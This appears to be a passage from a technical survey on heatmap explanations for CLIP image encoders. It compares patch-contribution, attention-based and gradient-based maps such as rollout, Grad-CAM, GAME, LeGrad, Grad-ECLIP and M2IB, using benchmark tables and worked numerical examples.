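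| Heads averaged | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five trials | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Place heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The rise from 48% to 73% is therefore the result for one model, and the best random choice of heads produced a rise of 10 points. In all three models, though, the place heads made more difference than random ones. Since only the direct contributions changed, they must affect CLIP's answers. This supports dividing the score among heads more than it supports dividing it among patches.

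Gandelsman and colleagues tested the patch values mainly by measuring how well they locate objects. For each of 4,276 ImageNet photographs with outlined objects, they made a map for the correct category, applied a threshold and compared the result with the outline. Before applying the threshold, they subtracted the average map over all ImageNet categories, so each patch's value became $c_i \cdot (w - \bar{w})$, where $\bar{w}$ is the average text vector. The resulting map shows what each patch adds to "dog" beyond what it adds to an average category. The subtraction also largely cancels the equal shares from layer normalisation.

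| Method | Pixels classified correctly | Mean intersection over union | Mean average precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | 52.81% | 33.57% | 54.37% |
| Partial LRP | 61.49% | 40.71% | 72.29% |
| Attention rollout | 60.63% | 40.64% | 74.47% |
| Raw attention | 65.67% | 43.83% | 76.05% |
| Grad-CAM | 70.27% | 44.50% | 70.30% |
| Method of Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) | 69.21% | 47.47% | 78.29% |
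| Patch contributions | 75.21% | 54.50% | 81.61% |

The contributions do best on all three measures. Raw attention uses only the class token's weights, not the text, so the 10.7-point gap in overlap suggests that the comparison with the text helps a good deal. Subtracting the average map may account for part of the lead.

### TraceCLIP: contributions as a way to find objects

Liu and colleagues examined the contributions one layer at a time. For layer $\ell$, they added up only that layer's heads and compared the resulting vector for each patch with the text vector of a category name. On COCO, they tested whether the patch with the highest response lies inside the named object's box, and whether the average vector of all patches in a box matches the right category best.

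| Vector used for each patch | ViT-B/16: brightest patch in box | ViT-B/16: right category for box | ViT-L/14: brightest patch in box | ViT-L/14: right category for box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Final patch vector | 19.9% | 11.3% | 14.0% | 8.7% |
| Value in the last layer | 21.8% | 8.4% | 26.4% | 7.4% |
| Contribution, fourth layer from the end | 38.4% | 7.9% | 60.8% | 35.8% |
| Contribution, third from the end | 60.9% | 25.5% | 60.9% | 32.9% |
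| Contribution, second from the end | 62.7% | 37.0% | 64.9% | 42.8% |
| Contribution, last layer | 65.7% | 43.1% | 68.9% | 47.1% |

The contributions also do not show the reversal seen in final patch vectors. With the last layer of ViT-B/16, the average response was 0.275 higher inside the box than outside it.

In ViT-B/16, the last attention block's output at each patch, which is what that patch receives from all positions, also does well on the brightest-patch test, at 48.9%. Adding the residual lowers this to 19.2%, close to the 15.7% for the vectors that enter the layer. The contributions, which are what the class token receives from each patch, do better than all of these, at 65.7%.

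The gap between values (21.8%) and contributions (65.7%) may come from the class token favouring the more informative heads at each patch, rather than from it giving the object more attention overall. Liu and colleagues compared boxes with texts by cosine, and the size of the responses suggests that they did the same for single patches. A cosine ignores a vector's length, so if the layer had only one head, the attention weight would cancel out, and values and contributions would give identical maps. In the three-patch example, A would again score 1.00 and B 0.96. With 12 heads, the weights still affect the result because they determine how the heads' outputs mix at each patch.

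A map of such cosines also no longer divides the CLIP score, because the cosines don't add up to it. These tests therefore provide evidence about localisation, but not about how faithful the map is.

*The Explainability Illusion* (Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli, 2026) describes a toy model that helps explain how a map of contributions can highlight the object when a map of the patch vectors highlights the background. The model is a one-layer transformer that classifies noisy one-dimensional "images" as accurately as any classifier could. Its value matrix is a multiple of the identity matrix, and the multiple can be positive or negative without changing the model's output. A negative multiple reverses the sign of each patch vector before it reaches the class token. A map of the patch vectors then highlights the background on average, although the class token still receives the information needed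 to identify the object. The example proves that this can happen, but not that CLIP works this way.

Contributions are less useful for labelling every patch in a picture. Liu and colleagues assigned each patch the category that best matched its last-layer contribution, and ViT-B/16 scored an average of 25.6% over five segmentation datasets. Using the plain values instead, as MaskCLIP does at its starting point, gave 26.3%. One possible reason is that the class token's attention weights the heads to summarise the picture, and this weighting may not suit patches that matter little to the summary.

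TraceCLIP, their segmentation method, therefore uses the contributions only as a guide to where one object ends and another begins. It works in four steps:

1. Give each patch a provisional category, the one that best matches its contribution, along with a confidence between 0 and 1.
2. Set a cost for moving between neighbouring patches. The cost is 1 if they have the same category and 1 plus the lower of their two confidences if they don't. Crossing from a "dog" patch with confidence 0.9 to a "grass" patch with confidence 0.6 costs 1.6.
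3. Find the cheapest path between every pair of patches. Its total cost is the distance $D_{ij}$.
4. Compute the attention weights $A_{ij}$ between patches by comparing queries with queries, as ClearCLIP does, and lower them for distant pairs.

Apart from a tiny constant added for numerical stability, the last step is

$$\tilde{A}_{ij} \propto A_{ij}\, G_{ij}^{1.5}, \qquad G_{ij} \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{D_{ij}^2}{2\rho^2}\right)$$

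where $\rho$ sets how quickly the weights fall with distance and each row of weights sums to one. The patches then exchange their last-layer values with these new weights, and the software compares the results with the category names.

The query comparison alone scored 37.5% on the five datasets, and the distances alone scored 30.1%. Combining them scored 39.8%, so adding the distances improved on the query comparison by 2.3 points. On three datasets that include a background category, TraceCLIP averaged 42.7% with ViT-B/16, compared with 41.4% for NACLIP, the next best training-free method. Like the maps from other methods that alter the last layer, TraceCLIP's final map does not divide the unaltered CLIP's score among the patches.

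### Heatmaps as prompts for larger models

Contribution maps can also help a larger model answer questions about pictures. In *Attention Prompting on Image for Large Vision-Language Models*, Yu, Yu and Wang (2024) compute a CLIP map for the question, lay it over the picture so that the less relevant parts fade, and give the altered picture to the larger model with the question.

Their map has two parts. The first, $a_i$, is the cosine between the question's text vector and patch $i$'s contribution, summed over the last few attention layers. This works well if the question names an object, but many questions don't name what a viewer has to look at. The second part, $b_i$, is therefore 1 minus the cosine between the text vector and the final patch vector. It makes use of the reversal, since subtracting from 1 fades the background and keeps the objects. The two parts combine as

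$$m_i = a_i + b_i - a_i b_i$$

A patch with $a_i = 0.5$ and $b_i = 0.4$ gets 0.7, so a patch stays visible if either value is high. The software then enlarges the grid and blurs it so that the square patches don't leave hard edges.

The table shows scores with and without the heatmap on four sets of questions. VisWiz has questions that blind people asked about their own photographs, MMMU has university-level exam questions, and MM-Vet has open-ended questions whose answers a GPT model grades.

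| Answering model | VisWiz | TextVQA | MMMU | MM-Vet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA | 60.9 → 61.3 | 48.3 → 48.8 | 35.2 → 37.5 | 32.8 → 35.3 |
| CogVLM | 53.5 → 54.0 | 78.4 → 79.0 | 36.4 → 37.1 | 49.6 → 52.5 |
| GPT-4V | 59.4 → 69.5 | 50.6 → 51.5 | 50.6 → 51.0 | 67.0 → 67.7 |
| Gemini | 50.3 → 58.6 | 56.7 → 59.1 | 35.1 → 37.7 | 59.0 → 60.5 |

All sixteen scores rise, but most gains are below three points. Yu and colleagues tested GPT-4V on only 200 random images from each of the first three sets, so its gain of 0.9 points on TextVQA amounts to about two questions. But on MME, another test of such models, heatmaps from CLIP's ViT-B and from the standard ViT-L lowered LLaVA's score from 85.5 to 83.5. Only heatmaps from a ViT-L with a finer grid, made from images of 336 by 336 pixels, raised the score to 87.2.

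These results show that the combined map often marks patches that are useful for answering the question. They are weak evidence about the patches' contributions to the CLIP score, since the second part of the map comes from final patch vectors. They also don't test faithfulness, because the model that answers the question is not the CLIP model whose score the map divides.

### Encoders without a class token

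CLIP's ResNets are the simplest case, because their image vector is already a weighted sum over grid positions, the property behind MaskCLIP. Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, write this sum out by head as

$$u = \sum_{h}\sum_{i=0}^{K} a_i^{h}\, W_{VO}^{h}\, z_i$$

where $z_1, \dots, z_K$ are the vectors at the $K$ grid positions and $a_i^h$ is the attention weight of position $i$ in head $h$. No feed-forward block follows, so apart from constant bias terms there is no remainder. The extra vector $z_0$ is the average of the others plus a position vector, so most of its share can go back to the grid positions it came from. The earlier layers don't allow such a split, because each residual addition there passes through a function that sets negative values to zero. By the last layer, convolution has also mixed information from a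 wide area into each position.

SigLIP's released encoders have no class token either. As *The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* (2026) explains for SigLIP 2, a learned vector called a probe supplies the query for one last attention operation over the final patch vectors. Its output $g$ then goes through a feed-forward block. With $h_i$ for the final patch vector after layer normalisation and $\alpha_i^k$ for the probe's attention to it in head $k$, the calculation is

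$$g = \sum_{k}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_i^{k}\, W_{VO}^{k}\, h_i, \qquad u = g + \mathrm{MLP}\big(\mathrm{LN}(g)\big)$$

The first term of $u$ splits among the patches as in CLIP, but the second does not, because the feed-forward block is nonlinear and works on the pooled vector. In CLIP, the feed-forward terms made little difference to accuracy, but that result may not hold for SigLIP, where this block changes the vector after the patches are combined. Replacing the block's output with its average over many images would show how much the undivided part matters.

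*The Metagame of Interpretability and Meta-Attributions* avoids the problem by adapting MaskCLIP. It sends each patch by itself through the whole pooling head, with an attention weight of 1, and compares the result with the text. This gives every patch a vector in the shared space, but these vectors do not add up to the image vector. Another option is to train a SigLIP model with a class token, as Schaffer and colleagues did to study patch vectors. CLIP's decomposition would apply to that model unchanged, but the result would describe the new model, not the released one.

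Some encoders form the image vector by averaging the final patch vectors. Balasubramanian and colleagues wrote a program that handles these and other designs automatically. It starts from the image vector, follows the computation backwards, and splits every sum it meets until it reaches a step that is not linear. Leaving out normalisation and projection, the part that patch $j$ adds through attention is

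$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{\ell}\sum_{h}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}\, W_{VO}^{\ell,h}\, \mathrm{LN}(x_j^{\ell-1})$$

Patch $j$ gets credit here for what it adds to every patch, since all of them count towards the average. The score can also be split by where information ends up, so that each patch gets the dot product of its final vector with the text, divided by $N$. Both methods give credits that sum to the score, but they can highlight different patches. For example, if a dog patch passes its information to a lawn patch, the first method credits the dog patch and the second credits the lawn patch.

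## How do attention-based and gradient-based maps work, and how do they differ from forward maps?

A patch contribution depends on the class token's attention to a patch, the information the patch passes to the class token, and the text. Attention-based maps use only the attention. Gradient-based maps use derivatives of the CLIP score, so they also depend on the text, but they require a backward pass. In one simple case, the derivatives give exactly the patch contributions of Gandelsman and colleagues. In most other cases the two differ, sometimes in sign.

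### Attention weights alone

CLIP's image encoder doesn't receive the text, so its attention weights for a given image are the same whether the word is "dog", "frisbee" or "ship". A map made from these weights alone is also the same for every word.

The simplest of these maps is raw attention, which averages the class token's weights in the last layer over the $H$ heads:

$$m_i = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\alpha_{0i}^{L,h}$$

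In the three-patch example, this gives A, B and C the values 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 for every word. Patch C would be brightest on the map for "dog", although it contributes nothing to the dot product with "dog". The weights come from queries and keys. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021) object in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers* that this leaves out the values, which carry the content. Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024) observe in *LeGrad* that raw attention tends to produce a few very bright spots, often in the background.

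Raw attention also ignores the mixing of information in earlier layers. Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to trace information back to the input. They worked on language models, but the method carries over to patches. It averages each layer's attention weights over the heads into a table $\bar{A}^{\ell}$, adds the identity matrix $I$ to represent the residual addition, and multiplies the layers together:

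$$\hat{A}^{\ell} = \tfrac{1}{2}\bar{A}^{\ell} + \tfrac{1}{2}I, \qquad R = \hat{A}^{L}\hat{A}^{L-1}\cdots\hat{A}^{1}$$

The map is the class token's row of $R$. Each entry is the total weight of all routes from one patch to the class token, where a route's weight is the product of the weights along it.

Suppose a two-layer encoder processes an image with one dog patch and one lawn patch. In layer 1, the lawn patch gives 0.6 of its attention to the dog patch and 0.4 to itself, while the dog patch and the class token attend only to themselves. In layer 2, the class token gives 0.8 of its attention to the lawn patch and 0.2 to the dog patch, and raw attention would show these values. Rollout counts the lawn patch's vector after layer 1 as 0.7 lawn and 0.3 dog. The class token then takes 0.4 from the lawn position and 0.1 from the dog position, and keeps 0.5 of its own vector. The lawn's total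 is 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.28 and the dog's is 0.4 × 0.3 + 0.1 = 0.22. Unlike patch contributions, rollout gives the dog patch credit for information that passed through the lawn position.

Abnar and Zuidema tested this on a six-layer model that predicts whether a verb should be singular or plural. They replaced one word at a time with a placeholder and recorded the effect on the prediction. At the last layer, the rank correlation with these effects was 0.29 for raw attention and 0.71 for rollout. For a sentence sentiment classifier, they compared both methods with gradients instead, and the correlations were only 0.09 for raw attention and 0.13 for rollout. Abnar and Zuidema urge caution because rollout rests on many simplifying assumptions.

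Rollout assumes that each layer passes on half of every vector unchanged, regardless of the vectors' actual lengths. It weights all heads equally and omits the value vectors and the feed-forward blocks. *Interior interpretability with attention rollout* (2026) therefore interprets the result as propagation through attention, not as the exact path of the model's internal vectors. Because attention weights are never negative, rollout also cannot distinguish a patch that raises the score from one that lowers it. Chefer and colleagues point out that opposing effects then add up across layers when they should cancel.

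None of this makes the map depend on the text. *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) notes the same limitation for classifiers, where rollout gives one map per image regardless of the class. Schneider (2026), in *On the Explainability of Vision–Language Models in Art History*, left attention-based methods out of a comparison of CLIP maps because earlier research had found that attention weights correlate only weakly with a feature's relevance to the decision.

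### The zero gradient at the final patch vectors

A gradient map starts from the CLIP score, which does depend on the text. The derivative of the score with respect to an intermediate number tells how fast the score would change if that number changed slightly. For the final patch vectors, this derivative is always zero:

$$\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_i^{L}} = 0 \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, N$$

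CLIP discards these vectors, so replacing all 49 of them in ViT-B/32 with random numbers would not change any CLIP score. But it would turn the direct similarity map into noise, because that map consists entirely of cosines with these vectors.

The main difference between the two families is that a gradient map can assign relevance only to things that affect the score, while a direct similarity map uses the final patch vectors, which cannot affect it. These vectors may still be informative about the score, because the last layer computes them from the same inputs that the class token uses. The formula doesn't guarantee this, so it has to be tested by experiment.

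The gradient is zero because of the class token, so this doesn't hold for every encoder. SigLIP's probe attends to the final patch vectors, and CLIP's ResNets pool the vectors of their last grid, so their gradients are generally not zero. Gradient-based and forward maps can even coincide. If an encoder averages its $N$ projected patch vectors and the score is a plain dot product with the text vector $w$, the derivative with respect to each patch vector $p_i$ is $w/N$. Taking its dot product with $p_i$ gives $p_i \cdot w/N$, which is a direct similarity map without the division by each patch vector's length.

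### Grad-CAM: one weight for each coordinate

*Grad-CAM* (2016) introduced its method for convolutional networks, using the gradients that flow into the last convolutional layer. To adapt it to a vision transformer, Bousselham and colleagues treat the coordinates of the patch vectors as the channels of a convolutional layer. They average the derivatives for each coordinate $k$ over all positions, then use the averages to weight the patch vectors:

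$$\omega_k = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\frac{\partial s}{\partial x_{ik}^{\ell}}, \qquad m_i = \left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_{k=1}^{d}\omega_k\, x_{ik}^{\ell}\right)^{+}$$

Here $d$ is the number of coordinates, and the plus sign means that negative results become zero.

Because of the zero gradient, Grad-CAM has to use a layer before the last. Zhao and colleagues use the output of the second-to-last layer. Bousselham and colleagues tried different layers and found that layer 8 of the 12 in ViT-B/16 worked best. The choice of layer therefore affects how well the method works.

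Bousselham and colleagues include the class token in the average. Its gradient is not zero in the last layer, so Grad-CAM would give a visible map there too. But this would defeat the purpose, because the weights would come entirely from the class token and would multiply patch vectors that have no effect on the score. The result would be close to a direct similarity map.

Averaging over positions can also remove a coordinate from the map. If a coordinate raises the score at a dog patch and lowers it equally at a lawn patch, its average weight is zero. Zhao and colleagues found that Grad-CAM highlights unrelated spots when applied to CLIP, and they suspect that the layer outputs of a vision transformer do not suit this kind of method.

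Papers use the name "Grad-CAM" for different calculations. Chefer and colleagues' version, which Bousselham and colleagues call AttentionCAM, weights the heads of the last attention layer by their average gradient and leaves out the patch vectors. Results for "Grad-CAM" from different papers may therefore come from different maps.

### GAME: attention weighted by its gradient

Chefer and colleagues follow attention through the layers, as rollout does, but weight each attention link by its effect on the output. Zhao and colleagues call this method GAME, Bousselham and colleagues call it CheferCAM, and it appears as HilaCAM in other comparisons. *No Token Left Behind* (Paiss, Chefer and Wolf, 2022) applied it to CLIP by taking derivatives of the CLIP score $s$.

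For each layer, $A^{\ell,h}$ is the table of attention weights in head $h$. GAME multiplies every weight by the derivative of the score with respect to it, sets negative products to zero and averages over the heads:

$$\bar{A}^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial A^{\ell,h}}\odot A^{\ell,h}\right)^{+}$$

A table $R$ starts as the identity matrix, and each layer updates it in turn:

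$$R \leftarrow R + \bar{A}^{\ell}R$$

After the last layer, the class token's row of $R$ holds the map. A link counts only if it carries attention and strengthening it would raise the score. Two texts can therefore give different maps from the same attention weights. In the last layer, only the class token's links have a gradient, because the links between patches affect only vectors that CLIP discards.

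GAME can credit a dog patch for information that reaches the class token through a lawn patch, but the credit shrinks quickly because the link weights are multiplied. If the weighted link from the lawn to the class token is 0.3 and the earlier link from the dog to the lawn is 0.2, the route adds 0.3 × 0.2 = 0.06 for the dog. Chefer and colleagues recognise that the gradients usually make these values small. They correct for this in models where image and text attend to each other, but the ordinary self-attention update, which Paiss and colleagues use for CLIP, has no such correction.

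Removing negative products before averaging also prevents heads from cancelling each other out. If one of two heads raises the score through a patch by 0.3 and the other lowers it by 0.3, the patch's total effect is zero. GAME replaces the negative value with zero and assigns the patch the average, 0.15.

Paiss and colleagues also used these maps to control where an image generator places objects. They rewarded the generator when an object's map overlapped with a box they had chosen. This requires the map to follow the object as the picture changes, but it need not account for the whole score.

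### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention

LeGrad, the method of Bousselham and colleagues, uses the derivative itself as the map instead of using it to weight the attention. It also replaces the CLIP score with a separate score for each layer. This score is the dot product of the text vector with the average of all the vectors in that layer. Leaving out normalisation and projection,

$$s^{\ell} = w\cdot\frac{1}{N+1}\sum_{i=0}^{N}x_i^{\ell}, \qquad m_j^{\ell} = \frac{1}{H(N+1)}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\sum_{i=0}^{N}\left(\frac{\partial s^{\ell}}{\partial \alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}}\right)^{+}$$

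The method averages the maps of all layers and scales the result from 0 to 1.

With ViT-B/16, 196 of the 197 vectors in each of LeGrad's averages are patch vectors, so its last-layer score depends almost entirely on vectors that CLIP discards. LeGrad differentiates this substitute score instead of CLIP's own score, so the argument that a gradient map highlights only what affects the CLIP score doesn't apply to it.

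Without the feed-forward block and the normalisation, the derivative simplifies. Position $i$ receives the value from patch $j$ multiplied by $\alpha_{ij}^{\ell,h}$, so the derivative with respect to this weight is the dot product of the text vector with that value, divided by $N + 1$. This derivative is the same for every $i$ and contains no attention weight. In this simplified case, LeGrad compares each patch's values with the text, much as MaskCLIP does, and removes negative results head by head. A forward pass would be enough to compute this, and the backward pass adds only the effect of that layer's normalisation and feed-forward block.

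The main reason to use all layers is that models differ in which layers form the relevant features. Bousselham and colleagues measured how strong each layer's map was inside the outlines of objects in PASCAL VOC photographs. The last layer contributed most in OpenAI's ViT-L/14, but the second-to-last did in MetaCLIP's model of the same size. For the category "person", the middle layers contributed more than usual. Averaging across layers avoids having to choose one for each model.

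For SigLIP, LeGrad sends each layer's vectors through the model's attention pooling and differentiates with respect to the pooling weights. Every explanation method that Bousselham and colleagues tried on SigLIP highlighted the same background areas regardless of the text. To remove these areas, they computed a second map for the uninformative text "a photo of" and blacked out every place where this map exceeded 0.8. Like CLIP Surgery's subtraction of an empty text, this makes the map show what is specific to the text, but it also hides anything that affects all texts alike.

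### Grad-ECLIP: gradients, values and loosened attention

Zhao and colleagues' method, Grad-ECLIP, works at the last layer's attention block, the last place where patches can affect the class token. If $v_i$ is the value at patch $i$ and $\alpha_{0i}$ the class token's attention to it, the block's output at the class token is $o = \sum_i \alpha_{0i}v_i$. The method computes the derivative of the score with respect to each coordinate $k$ of this output, which Zhao and colleagues call the channel weight:

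$$\omega_k = \frac{\partial s}{\partial o_k}$$

The value for a patch is then

$$m_i = \left(\sum_k \omega_k\, \lambda_i\, v_{ik}\right)^{+}$$

where $\lambda_i$ is a spatial weight. The natural choice for $\lambda_i$ would be the attention weight $\alpha_{0i}$, but Zhao and colleagues found that the softmax puts nearly all its weight on very few patches. With these weights, the maps looked the same as raw attention. Their earlier conference paper, *Gradient-based Visual Explanation for Transformer-based CLIP* (2024), already gives this sparseness as the reason for not relying on attention maps.

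They therefore replace the softmax with a looser weight. It scales the matches between the class token's query $q_0$ and the patches' keys so that the lowest becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1:

$$\lambda_i = \frac{q_0\cdot k_i - \min_j q_0\cdot k_j}{\max_j q_0\cdot k_j - \min_j q_0\cdot k_j}$$

If three patches have scaled matches of 10, 8 and 0, a softmax gives them weights of about 0.88, 0.12 and 0.00004. The loosened weights are 1, 0.8 and 0. The second patch is now almost as prominent as the first, although the class token weights the first about seven times as heavily. Loosening can make the whole object visible, but the map no longer splits the sum that CLIP computed into each patch's contribution.

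To make a map, Grad-ECLIP also changes the attention block, merging the base model's 12 heads into one with a single softmax over all channels. Zhao and colleagues report that keeping the heads separate also highlights the surroundings of the named object, and that individual heads highlight different regions. Since CLIP itself uses separate heads, the surroundings may have affected its score, and if so, a faithful map would have to include them.

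Merging the heads may also cause some of the sparseness. The match in the merged head is the sum of the 12 heads' matches, divided by a larger constant. If all 12 heads prefer one patch to another by the same margin, the margin in the merged head is $\sqrt{12}$ (about 3.5) times as large, which makes the softmax much sharper. Whether this happens in practice depends on how much the heads agree.

These changes weaken Zhao and colleagues' objection to methods that alter CLIP's architecture. Grad-ECLIP's channel weights come from a real derivative, but with the merged head, the differentiated score can differ from CLIP's own. The loosened attention weights depart further from the original model. A map that used the original heads and attention weights would reflect CLIP's score more closely, even if it looked worse.

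### When gradients give the patch contributions

The connection between gradient maps and patch contributions can be derived in a few lines. Let

$$a_i = \sum_h \alpha_{0i}^{L,h}\,W_{VO}^{L,h}\,\mathrm{LN}(x_i^{L-1})$$

be what the last attention layer adds to the class token from patch $i$. This is the patch's weighted value. The derivation needs three assumptions: the score is the plain dot product $u \cdot w$, the mean and spread in the final layer normalisation stay fixed, and the last feed-forward block has no effect. Everything after the attention sum is then a matrix $M$ and a constant vector $b$:

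$$u = M\Big(x_0^{L-1} + \sum_{i=0}^{N} a_i\Big) + b$$

With $o$ now standing for the sum of all the $a_i$, the derivative of the score is

$$\frac{\partial (u\cdot w)}{\partial o} = M^{\top}w$$

Multiplying this gradient by one patch's weighted value gives

$$(M^{\top}w)\cdot a_i = w\cdot(M a_i) = c_i^{L}\cdot w$$

where $c_i^L$ is the last layer's part of the patch contribution, apart from the equal share of $b$ that Gandelsman and colleagues give to each term. So in this case the gradient map and the contribution map are identical, and computing it doesn't require a backward pass.

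The same calculation shows what each gradient method changes. The derivative of the score with respect to one attention weight is the gradient multiplied by the unweighted value. Multiplying this derivative by the attention weight and summing over the heads gives the same patch contribution. GAME computes this product in the last layer, but it removes negative values in each head and also combines earlier layers. Grad-ECLIP would give the contribution if it kept the original heads, used the ordinary attention weights and did not remove negative values.

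CLIP's score is a cosine, however, so its gradient also takes the length of the image vector into account. If $w$ has length 1 and $\hat{u}$ is the image vector scaled to length 1, the product of gradient and weighted value becomes

$$\frac{c_i^L\cdot w - s\,(c_i^L\cdot\hat{u})}{\|u\|}$$

The first term is the patch's share of the score, and the second is a deduction for how much the patch lengthens the image vector. A patch gets a positive value only if its contribution matches the text better than the rest of the image vector does, in which case adding more of it would turn the image vector towards the text.

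### The three-patch example with the cosine

In the example, the image vector is (−1.7, 3.1), its length is 3.54, and its CLIP score for "dog" is 0.413. The gradient of this score with respect to the image vector is (0.226, 0.124). The weighted values are (0.3, 0.4) for A, (0.8, 0.6) for B and (−2.8, 2.1) for C. For A, gradient times weighted value is

$$0.226 \times 0.3 + 0.124 \times 0.4 \approx 0.117$$

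The same calculation gives 0.255 for B and −0.372 for C. The table compares this with the other maps for "dog".

| Map for "dog" | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.700 |
| Direct similarity | 1.000 | 0.960 | 0.000 |
| Patch contribution as a share of the score | 0.141 | 0.272 | 0.000 |
| Gradient times weighted value | 0.117 | 0.255 | −0.372 |
| GAME | 0.117 | 0.255 | 0.000 |
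| Grad-ECLIP with loosened weights | 0.000 | 0.454 | 0.000 |

The patch contributions add up to the score, 0.413, but the gradient values add up to zero because the cosine doesn't depend on the image vector's length. Doubling all three weighted values would double the image vector and leave the score unchanged, so their effects must cancel. In a real CLIP model, the zero sum also includes terms from earlier layers and the feed-forward blocks, so the values for the last layer's patches need not add up to zero on their own.

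Patch C adds nothing to the dot product with "dog", so its share of the score is 0. It turns negative because it accounts for about 90% of the image vector's length, which leads to a deduction of 0.372.

Grad-ECLIP sets patch C's negative value to zero, so C looks on the map like a patch with no effect, although it is the main reason the score for "dog" is low. Zhao and colleagues remove negative values because they want to show only what supports the match. The resulting map can't show why CLIP gives a photograph of a dog a low score. A map in two colours, one for positive values and one for negative, would keep this information.

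The loosened weights also remove patch A, because scaling always sets the lowest weight to zero. Attention weights of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.7 correspond to loosened weights of 0, 0.36 and 1. Losing one patch out of 196 matters little, but the loosened weights can change which patches appear as well as how bright they are.

### What a derivative misses

A derivative describes the effect of a very small change, but people often read a heatmap as showing what would happen if a patch were gone. The next table compares the two in the example. "Removal" takes a patch's weighted value out of the sum and leaves the others unchanged. A positive removal value means the score falls.

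| Patch | "dog": gradient value | "dog": fall after removal | "grass": gradient value | "grass": fall after removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.117 | 0.127 | 0.062 | 0.073 |
| B | 0.255 | 0.272 | 0.135 | 0.170 |
| C | −0.372 | −0.569 | −0.197 | 0.204 |

The gradient gives a good estimate of the effect of removing A or B, but not C. For "dog", it underestimates how much the score would rise without C. For "grass", the estimate is a rise, but the score actually falls from 0.88 to 0.67. Halving C's weighted value does raise the score, to 0.99, because the image vector turns towards the word, but removing C entirely turns the vector past it. Both GAME and Grad-ECLIP would leave C dark on the map for "grass", although removing C lowers the score more than removing A or B.

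Gradients also vanish when the score reaches a maximum, which is called saturation. If the photograph consisted only of patch A, the image vector would point exactly along "dog" and the score would be 1. No small change could raise the score, so the gradient would be zero and the map would be blank, even though patch A produced the score.

A similar effect occurs inside the network, where the derivative of a softmax weight $\alpha$ with respect to its own match is $\alpha(1-\alpha)$. This is 0.25 when the weight is 0.5 but about 0.01 when the weight is 0.99. A method that differentiates through the attention weights, such as Grad-CAM at an earlier layer, can therefore measure almost no effect from the match that determined where the class token attended. GAME avoids this problem in the last layer because it differentiates with respect to the weights themselves.

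Some methods measure the effect of larger changes to the input. Integrated Gradients adds up derivatives along a path from a baseline input to the real one, so it can register an effect that has levelled off by the time the path reaches the real input. ScoreCAM, one of the methods that Schneider compares, uses no gradient. It applies different masks to the image and computes the CLIP score for each masked copy. This measures actual changes in the score, but it requires many forward passes, and the result depends on the masks.

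### What a derivative adds

Gradients can include the indirect effects that patch contributions leave out. Grad-CAM at layer 8, for example, accounts for all the effects of a small change in a patch vector on layers 9 to 12. If a lawn patch later picks up information about the dog from a dog patch, part of the gradient leads back to the dog patch. GAME does the same for each attention link. However, the patch vectors in layer 8 already contain information from other parts of the image, and neither method can fully undo that mixing.

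Some gradient maps lack this advantage. Grad-ECLIP for images uses only the last attention layer, so its gradient passes only through the last feed-forward block, the final normalisation and the projection. If the lawn patch picked up information about the dog in layer 3, Grad-ECLIP credits that information to the lawn patch, as the patch contributions do. LeGrad uses every layer, but it compares each layer's vectors directly with the text, skipping the layers that follow. Zhao and colleagues found that adding more layers to Grad-ECLIP's image maps made them less faithful.

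### M2IB: a mask fitted to each image

Wang, Rudner and Wilson (2023), in *Visual Explanations of Image-Text Representations via Multi-Modal Information Bottleneck Attribution*, use gradients to fit a mask instead of reading the map from a single derivative. Their method, M2IB, adds noise to the vectors in one layer of the image encoder and searches for the information that CLIP can lose without lowering the score. If $f$ holds the vectors of that layer and $\varepsilon$ is random noise, the rest of the encoder receives

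$$Z = \lambda\odot f + \sigma(1-\lambda)\odot\varepsilon$$

where $\sigma$ sets the strength of the noise. A mask value $\lambda$ of 1 keeps the original number, and a value of 0 replaces it with noise. The software adjusts the mask to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\cos(u(Z), w)\big] - \beta\, K(\lambda)$$

The first term is the average CLIP score with the noisy vectors. $K(\lambda)$ measures how much information about the original vectors remains, and $\beta$ sets how strongly that information is penalized. The final mask shows which parts raise the score enough to outweigh the penalty for keeping them.

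M2IB fits a new mask for every image–text pair. Wang and colleagues run ten steps on ten copies of each pair, for a total of 100 forward passes, each with different noise. Because M2IB replaces information and recomputes the score, it can capture the effects of larger changes than a single derivative can. Wang and colleagues also checked that the maps change when they randomise CLIP's weights, which would not happen if the method only traced edges in the photograph.

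The map depends on the layer, the noise strength and $\beta$, as Wang and colleagues warn. In captions that mention a sea and a bridge, M2IB highlighted only part of each. They suggest that CLIP may rely on just a few features there, but they also found that a smaller $\beta$ enlarges the highlighted area, so the size of a bright region partly reflects the choice of $\beta$. A smaller bright region is not necessarily more faithful, although *TIB* (2026), which compares a newer method of this kind with M2IB, presents more concentrated maps as an improvement.

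## What does a map for one word say about that word's part in the score?

A gradient map explains CLIP's score for a whole text. TCLIP, the forward map by Khan and Lee, instead gives each word its own map, made of the cosines between that word's final vector and the final patch vectors. What this map shows about the word's effect on the score depends on what the word's vector contains and whether CLIP uses that vector to compute the score.

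### Three vectors for one word

Because of the causal mask, the vector that TCLIP uses for "dog" differs between "a dog" and "a toy dog", but not between "a dog" and "a dog on a sofa".

The CLIP score uses neither the final patch vectors nor the final word vectors. The end token attends to the words' vectors only in earlier layers, and only those earlier vectors received a training signal.

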